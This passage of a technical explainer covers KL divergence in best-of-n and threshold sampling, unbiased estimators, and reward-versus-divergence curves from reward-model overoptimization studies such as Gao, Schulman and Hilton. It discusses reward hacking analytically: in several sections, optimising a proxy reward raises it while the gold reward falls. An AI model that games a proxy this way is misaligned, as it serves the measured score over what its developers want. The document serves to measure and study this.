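Real systems usually stop after some number of draws. If a system stops after n failures and returns its last draw, it returns an acceptable response with probability 1 − (1−w)ⁿ, and the relative probabilities within the acceptable and unacceptable groups stay the same. Best-of-n sampling with a pass-or-fail reward produces the same policy, so the two-level formula for that case gives the divergence. Stopping at the first acceptable response reduces the number of draws but doesn't change the divergence. With w = 0.2 and n = 16, the system makes 4.9 draws on average instead of 16, and its divergence is still 1.44 nats.

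The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ threshold policy), is infinite because responses that π can produce but that miss the threshold become impossible. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) uses a softer filter with a minimum acceptance rate ε. This filter lowers a text's probability by at most a factor of 1/ε, so the loss per token on a text of L tokens rises by at most log(1/ε)/L. For ε = 0.01 and 100 tokens, this bound is 0.046 nats per token.

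### Estimating the divergence by counting draws

The acceptance rate w is usually unknown and differs from prompt to prompt. Pooling all prompts into one rate underestimates the divergence. If half the prompts have w = 0.5 and the other half w = 0.01, the average of log(1/w) is 2.65 nats, but the pooled rate of 0.255 gives 1.37.

Beirami and colleagues avoid the problem with the same harmonic sum that estimates the logarithm of a winner's rank without bias. If M is the number of draws up to and including the accepted one, the estimate of log(1/w) is the harmonic number

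H_(M−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1),

with H₀ = 0. A response accepted on the first draw gives an estimate of 0, one accepted on the second gives 1, and one accepted on the fourth gives 1.83.

*Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) has a short proof, which it adapts from a 1959 theorem by de Groot. The term 1/j appears in the sum whenever M is greater than j, meaning that the first j draws all failed. This has probability (1−w)ʲ. Taking the average term by term gives

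average of H_(M−1) = (1−w) + (1−w)²/2 + (1−w)³/3 + … = −log w = log(1/w).

The middle step is the Taylor series of −log(1−x) at x = 1−w. The same series shows that no other function of M is unbiased for every w. Any function that is zero at M = 1 is a sum of terms aⱼ over j below M, and its average is the sum of aⱼ·(1−w)ʲ. Two power series agree for every w only if their coefficients agree, so each aⱼ must be 1/j. (A nonzero value at M = 1 would add a constant, which the series for log(1/w) doesn't have.)

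Replacing H_(M−1) with the more obvious log M gives a biased estimate. When w is small, log M averages about 0.58 nats below log(1/w).

A single estimate is noisy, but its standard deviation is at most π/√6, or 1.28 nats, for any w (π here is the number 3.14…). Averaging about 165 runs therefore reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 nats. The runs can again use different prompts, although differences between the prompts add their own sampling error. Each run takes 1/w draws on average, so a smaller w requires more draws.

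For a single prompt, it is more efficient to keep drawing until r responses have been acceptable. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) gives the corresponding unbiased estimate of log(1/w),

H_(N−1) − H_(r−1),

where N is the total number of draws. If the fifth acceptable response arrives on draw 60, for example, the estimate is 2.58 nats. When w is small and r = 5, the standard deviation is about 0.47 nats. Averaging five separate estimates takes the same number of draws on average and gives 0.57.

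## Drawing and reading reward-versus-divergence curves

A reward-versus-divergence curve for best-of-n sampling has one point for each n, with the average reward of the returned responses on the vertical axis and the KL divergence from the reference policy on the horizontal axis. Researchers estimate the reward from samples but usually calculate the divergence from n with the formula log n − (n−1)/n. When the formula overstates the divergence, the points lie too far to the right, but their heights are unaffected.

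### One pool of responses for every n

To measure the gold reward at n = 64, one could run best-of-64 sampling many times and average the winners' gold rewards. Each run would spend 64 responses on a single number, and none of them would help with n = 32. An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, gives a cheaper method, which averages over every subset of n responses from one pool of N, like the earlier average of dₙ. With the pool sorted from lowest to highest proxy reward, and gᵢ as the gold reward of the response in position i, the estimate is

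Σ wᵢ · gᵢ, where wᵢ = (i−1 choose n−1) / (N choose n).

The weight wᵢ is again the share of subsets in which response i has the highest proxy reward. Each subset gives an unbiased estimate, so the average of these estimates is also unbiased.

Suppose five responses, sorted by proxy reward, have gold rewards 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4:

| n | Weights, from lowest to highest proxy reward | Estimated gold reward |
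|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.0 |

Five responses are enough to draw a whole curve, including the fall at the end, where the response with the highest proxy reward has only the second-highest gold reward.

The binomial coefficients become enormous for realistic pools. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which uses 256 responses per prompt, computes the weights from logarithms of the gamma function to keep the numbers manageable. Another way is to start with the top response, whose weight is n/N, and multiply the weight of each response i by (i−n)/(i−1) to get the weight of response i−1.

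The estimate gets noisier as n approaches N. If the gold rewards of similarly ranked responses vary with variance s², this adds about s²·n/(2N) to the variance of the estimate, for large n well below N. That is half of what it would add if we averaged N/n separate best-of-n runs. At n = N, the estimate for each prompt is the gold reward of one response. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts and plotted n up to 8,192. The last point on such a curve averages only 128 of the more than one million responses in the pool.

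Neighbouring points on the curve reuse the same responses, so their errors are nearly the same, and the whole curve can be too high or too low even if it looks smooth. Resampling the prompts and recomputing the curve each time gives a better estimate of the uncertainty.

When responses have the same proxy reward, the order in which they are sorted affects the estimate. *Whether or Where?* averages the gold rewards within each tied block, which corresponds to breaking ties at random. Sorting longer or likelier responses last within a block would give an estimate for a different best-of-n policy.

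The gold reward can also be a stand-in for human ratings. *WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on a separate split of the data, to predict how people would rate the selected answers. The predictions were good for n up to 64. The researchers expected them to become too optimistic at larger n, because strong enough selection would eventually favor answers that the second model also overrates.

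### The horizontal axis

For best-of-n sampling, the usual horizontal coordinate is log n − (n−1)/n, which has no sampling error but can be higher than the true divergence. For reinforcement learning, the horizontal coordinate is the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, averaged over sampled responses. This average has sampling error, but it is unbiased if both probabilities are computed with the right sampling settings.

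Each point on a reinforcement-learning curve also needs its own policy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) trains policies with different KL-penalty weights, then plots their reward-model scores against divergence on held-out prompts at the end of training. Using checkpoints from a single run takes less compute, and they cover a range of divergences because divergence generally grows during training.

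Recent papers differ in how they describe the best-of-n coordinate. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, treat the formula as exact and convert divergences from 0 to 5 nats into values of n from 1 to 405. Aouad and colleagues call it the "conventional" coordinate for optimisation pressure. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* correctly gives it as an upper bound, but then concludes that all reward models face the same optimisation pressure at a given n. That doesn't follow, because a reward model that often gives tied scores moves the policy less than one that never does, even though the formula gives the same value for both.

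Alternatively, one can calculate the divergence from the share of the pool's responses at each reward level, as described earlier. The *WebGPT* weights are unsuitable for this, because at n = N they put everything on one response. Even without ties, this would give a divergence of log N, which is almost 1 nat too high.

### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The best-known curves of this kind come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this gold model's comparisons of response pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and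 recorded the gold reward throughout. For the best-of-n points, they estimated the reward with the *WebGPT* estimator and calculated the divergence with the log n formula.

They set the initial policy's average gold reward to 0 and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple functions fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

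Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and β sets how strongly it bends down. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, for example, it peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, or 4 nats, and returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

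They chose the best-of-n function after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The prediction held. This is strong evidence, because they fixed the shape of the curve before running the larger experiment. But it's evidence about reward and n. For large n, the fitted function is practically

α·√(log n − 1) − β·(log n − 1),

which contains no measured divergence. The prediction would have succeeded just as well if the true divergence at n = 60,000 had been 7 nats.

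Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) explain part of the shape theoretically in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They prove that when a policy reweights a set of items by the exponential of their proxy reward, the gain in gold reward for small changes is A·√KL + B·KL plus smaller terms. This is the best-of-n function with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A is √2 times the covariance of the proxy and gold rewards, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy. For a perfect proxy, the first term equals the square-root bound on the gain.

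But their tests stop at 0.1 nats, and best-of-2 sampling without ties already reaches 0.19. The theorem therefore can't explain why the same shape holds up to 10 nats. Choi and colleagues treat best-of-n sampling as a separate case and measure its divergence on a pilot set of scored items.

Aouad and colleagues approach the curve from the amount of training data. In their model, gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a policy learns about them only from M pairwise comparisons. They prove that its gain is at most

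σ · √( 2·min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where K is the divergence and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond about log(pM) nats, further divergence can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which responses are best. In their experiments, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward over all n up to 8,192. For their smallest proxy, the peak followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992, but plain log M did almost as well, at 0.990.

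### What the correction changes

Replacing the formula with the true divergence moves best-of-n points to the left or leaves them where they are. Beirami and colleagues conclude that published curves based on the formula are conservative and that the true curve is never worse. This is right for any curve that keeps rising, because a point that moves left has the same reward at a lower divergence.

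When the gold reward rises and then falls, the true curve can be lower than the published one at some divergences. Suppose the reward peaks at n = 64, where the formula gives 3.17 nats but the true divergence is 2.2. At 3.17 nats, the true curve may already be well past its peak. Still, the best reward available within any divergence budget is at least as high as the published curve suggests, because every n that fits the budget according to the formula also fits it in reality.

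The corrected peak has the same height and the same n but fewer nats. Someone who uses an uncorrected best-of-n plot to choose a safe divergence for reinforcement learning could therefore set the limit too high, even without the differences between the two methods.

The correction affects published conclusions differently:

| Conclusion from a plot that uses the formula | After the correction |
|---|---|
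| Best-of-n gets more reward than reinforcement learning at the same divergence | Still true while the best-of-n curve is rising, often by a wider margin |
| Reinforcement learning gets more reward than best-of-n at the same divergence | Could reverse |
| One reward model gives better results than another at the same n | Unchanged |
| Gold reward peaks at K nats under best-of-n | It peaks at K nats or fewer |

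Duan and colleagues' best-of-n test compares reward models, so the third row applies. The order of the models at each n depends only on the heights of their curves. That order could change only if someone compared the models at equal true divergence and some models gave tied scores more often than others.

For long responses with distinct scores, the shift is too small to see. If no outcome has a probability above 1/n, the formula is at most about 0.04 nats too high, which changes d by about 0.01 at 3 nats.

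A few short-answer prompts can visibly change the curve, particularly at large n. Gao and colleagues used a broad range of instructions. If one prompt in ten had only two equally likely responses and the formula were exact for the rest, it would overstate the average divergence by 0.25 nats at n = 64 and 0.93 nats at n = 60,000. The error would stretch the right-hand side of the curve and make the decline look gentler than it is.

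The same error matters when researchers compare best-of-n sampling with the best possible policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the exact frontier, which is the highest average reward any policy can reach at each divergence, and finds that best-of-n sampling follows it closely in experiments. When the formula is used to plot divergence, a best-of-n point can look further from the frontier than it is. It can appear above the frontier only if there are errors in the estimated rewards or in the frontier itself.

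### Win rates and the coin

Many papers plot a *win rate* on the vertical axis instead of an average reward. The win rate is the probability that a response from the new policy beats a fresh response from the reference policy, with a tie counting as half a win, so the reference policy has a win rate of 0.5 against itself.

If a fair coin is flipped n times and heads is better than tails, best-of-n sampling returns tails with probability 1/2ⁿ. Counting a tie as half a win, heads has a win rate of 0.75 against a single flip, compared with 0.25 for tails. The overall win rate is 0.75 − 0.5/2ⁿ.

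| n | Win rate for the coin | n/(n+1) | True divergence | Log n formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.719 | 0.800 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 0.748 | 0.889 | 0.668 | 1.204 |
| 64 | 0.750 | 0.985 | 0.693 | 3.174 |

Beirami and colleagues plot this example both ways. On the formula's axis, the win rate flattens and the curve continues to the right indefinitely, so divergence appears to keep growing without raising the win rate. The corrected curve ends at a win rate of 0.75 and a divergence of log 2 nats. A long flat stretch in a published best-of-n curve can thus mean that the policy has stopped changing.

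The column n/(n+1) is the highest win rate that best-of-n sampling can reach. The n candidates and the fresh reference response are n+1 independent draws, so without ties each is equally likely to be the best, and the reference response wins with probability 1/(n+1). Ties can only lower the win rate, because a tie counts as exactly half a win. If a small random bonus separated equal rewards instead, best-of-n would select the tied candidate with the largest bonus, which would beat a tied reference response at least half the time.

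The ceiling also holds when a different judge compares the responses, as long as the judge's preferences come from a score for each response. Selecting by that judge's score would give the highest possible win rate, which is at most n/(n+1). So if a paper reports that best-of-4 beats its own reference policy 85% of the time, the excess over 80% must come from sampling error, an inconsistent judge or a baseline with different settings. The ceiling doesn't apply to win rates against anything other than the reference policy, such as the human-written summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used.

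When rewards never tie, best-of-n sampling has a win rate of n/(n+1) at log n − (n−1)/n nats. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that no best-of-n curve can rise above the one through these points. The coin is consistent with this, since it reaches a win rate of 0.75 at 0.69 nats, while a model without ties reaches it at 0.43 nats, with n = 3. The coin's corrected curve lies above the one the formula gives but still below the curve for a model without ties.

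Threshold sampling has a win rate of 1 − w/2 when rewards don't tie and a single draw passes the threshold with probability w. At a divergence of 0.636 nats, the win rate is 0.735, compared with 0.8 for best-of-4. The difference shrinks as the divergence grows. At 3.17 nats, the win rate is 0.979 for threshold sampling and 0.985 for best-of-n.

### Comparing methods by their divergence

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold reward and to reach the point where the gold reward starts to fall. Correcting the best-of-n divergence could only strengthen this finding. They nevertheless advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

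Their reason is that divergence includes every change to the policy, whether or not it affects the reward. Training could make a model prefer one synonym to another throughout its responses, which would add divergence but leave both rewards unchanged. A small, targeted change could alter the model's behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. Best-of-n sampling searches close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows roughly like log n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts where the last one ended, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

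The OpenAI post likewise notes that "not all nats are equal". A higher best-of-n curve is good evidence that best-of-n gets more reward per nat. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning at 10 nats has optimised the proxy harder than best-of-n at 5, or damaged the model's other abilities more.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward avoids the problem because it doesn't use divergence. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike on such a plot. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. Stiennon and colleagues likewise found that people judged summaries from the two methods to be similar in quality when their average reward was equal, although the reinforcement-learning policy was further from the supervised model.

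Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold reward, so a plot of proxy reward alone would have made the penalty look useful. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### The temperature of the reference policy

Stiennon and colleagues sampled their best-of-n candidates from their summariser at temperature 0.7, so their best-of-n divergences are measured from the model at that temperature. If the reinforcement learning divergences are computed from probabilities at temperature 1, the two sets are measured from different distributions and shouldn't be plotted on the same axis.

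Write π_T for the model at the sampling temperature and π₁ for the same model at temperature 1. Since log ratios add,

KL(πₙ ‖ π₁) = KL(πₙ ‖ π_T) + average of log( π_T(y)/π₁(y) ),

where the average is over responses y that best-of-n sampling returns. The log n formula is an upper bound on the first term only. The second is easy to estimate by computing each returned response's log-probability at both temperatures and averaging the difference.

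This extra term can be as large as the first. Suppose a summary has 40 tokens, and each is a choice between one token with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. At temperature 0.7 the probabilities become 0.879 and 0.121. The average log ratio is about 0.022 nats per token, or 0.87 nats for the summary. The formula gives 1.2 nats for best-of-8 sampling, so the total distance from the model at temperature 1 would be about 2.1 nats if selection doesn't change the mix of likely and unlikely tokens. If the reward function prefers the likely tokens, the extra term can reach 3.8 nats. If it strongly prefers the unlikely ones, the term can be negative.

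Ignoring temperature therefore usually places best-of-n points too far to the left, and ignoring ties places them too far to the right, so a plot with both errors isn't reliably conservative. An extra nat or two would matter little in a comparison with Stiennon and colleagues' final reinforcement-learning policies, which are at 14 and 18 nats, but it could change a comparison with their most lightly optimised policy, which is at 1.8 nats.

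Aouad and colleagues avoid the mismatch by sampling at temperature 1 and using the same responses for both their methods. Either temperature works as the reference, as long as every method on the plot uses the same one.

For the trained policy too, reward and divergence should be measured at the same sampling settings. In their final human evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues sampled from all models at temperature zero, where each model gives one fixed summary per post. A divergence computed from samples at temperature 1 doesn't apply to those summaries.

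### Choosing n for a divergence budget

The divergence stays within K nats as long as log n − (n−1)/n is at most K. The largest such n is very nearly e^(K+1) − 1, rounded down. For a limit of 3 nats, e⁴ − 1 is 53.6, which gives n = 53. The formula gives 2.99 nats for 53 candidates and 3.01 for 54.

| Budget in nats | Largest n |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 53 |
| 5 | 402 |
| 10 | 59,873 |

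This works as a safety limit for every prompt and every reward function because the formula is an upper bound, but it may be stricter than necessary. In the earlier example of a checker that passes 20% of responses, the divergence never exceeds 1.61 nats, so any n stays within a budget of 3 nats.

Using the formula to match best-of-n to a reinforcement-learning policy can put best-of-n at a disadvantage. If the policy is at 3 nats, the formula gives an n of about 53, but the true divergence of best-of-53 sampling may be well below 3 nats. It is better to estimate the true divergence at several values of n and pick the one where it is closest to the policy's. On prompts with few possible outcomes, there may be no match at any n.

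Both calculations assume that the budget is measured from the distribution the candidates are drawn from. If it is measured from the model at another temperature, one first has to subtract the previous section's extra term from the budget. That term depends on which responses are selected, so one has to estimate it at the value of n being used.

### What to report with a curve

- The values of n, the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt, with error bars from resampling the prompts.
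- The reference policy's temperature and any truncation of unlikely tokens, with the same reference for every method.
- The rule for breaking ties and the average number of tied pairs per prompt at the largest n.
- Whether the best-of-n divergence is an estimate or the log n formula. If it is the formula, label the axis "upper bound".
- For reinforcement learning, the number of samples behind each divergence, and whether the points are separate runs or checkpoints of one run.
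- The proxy reward at every point as well as the gold reward, so that readers can compare methods without the divergence.
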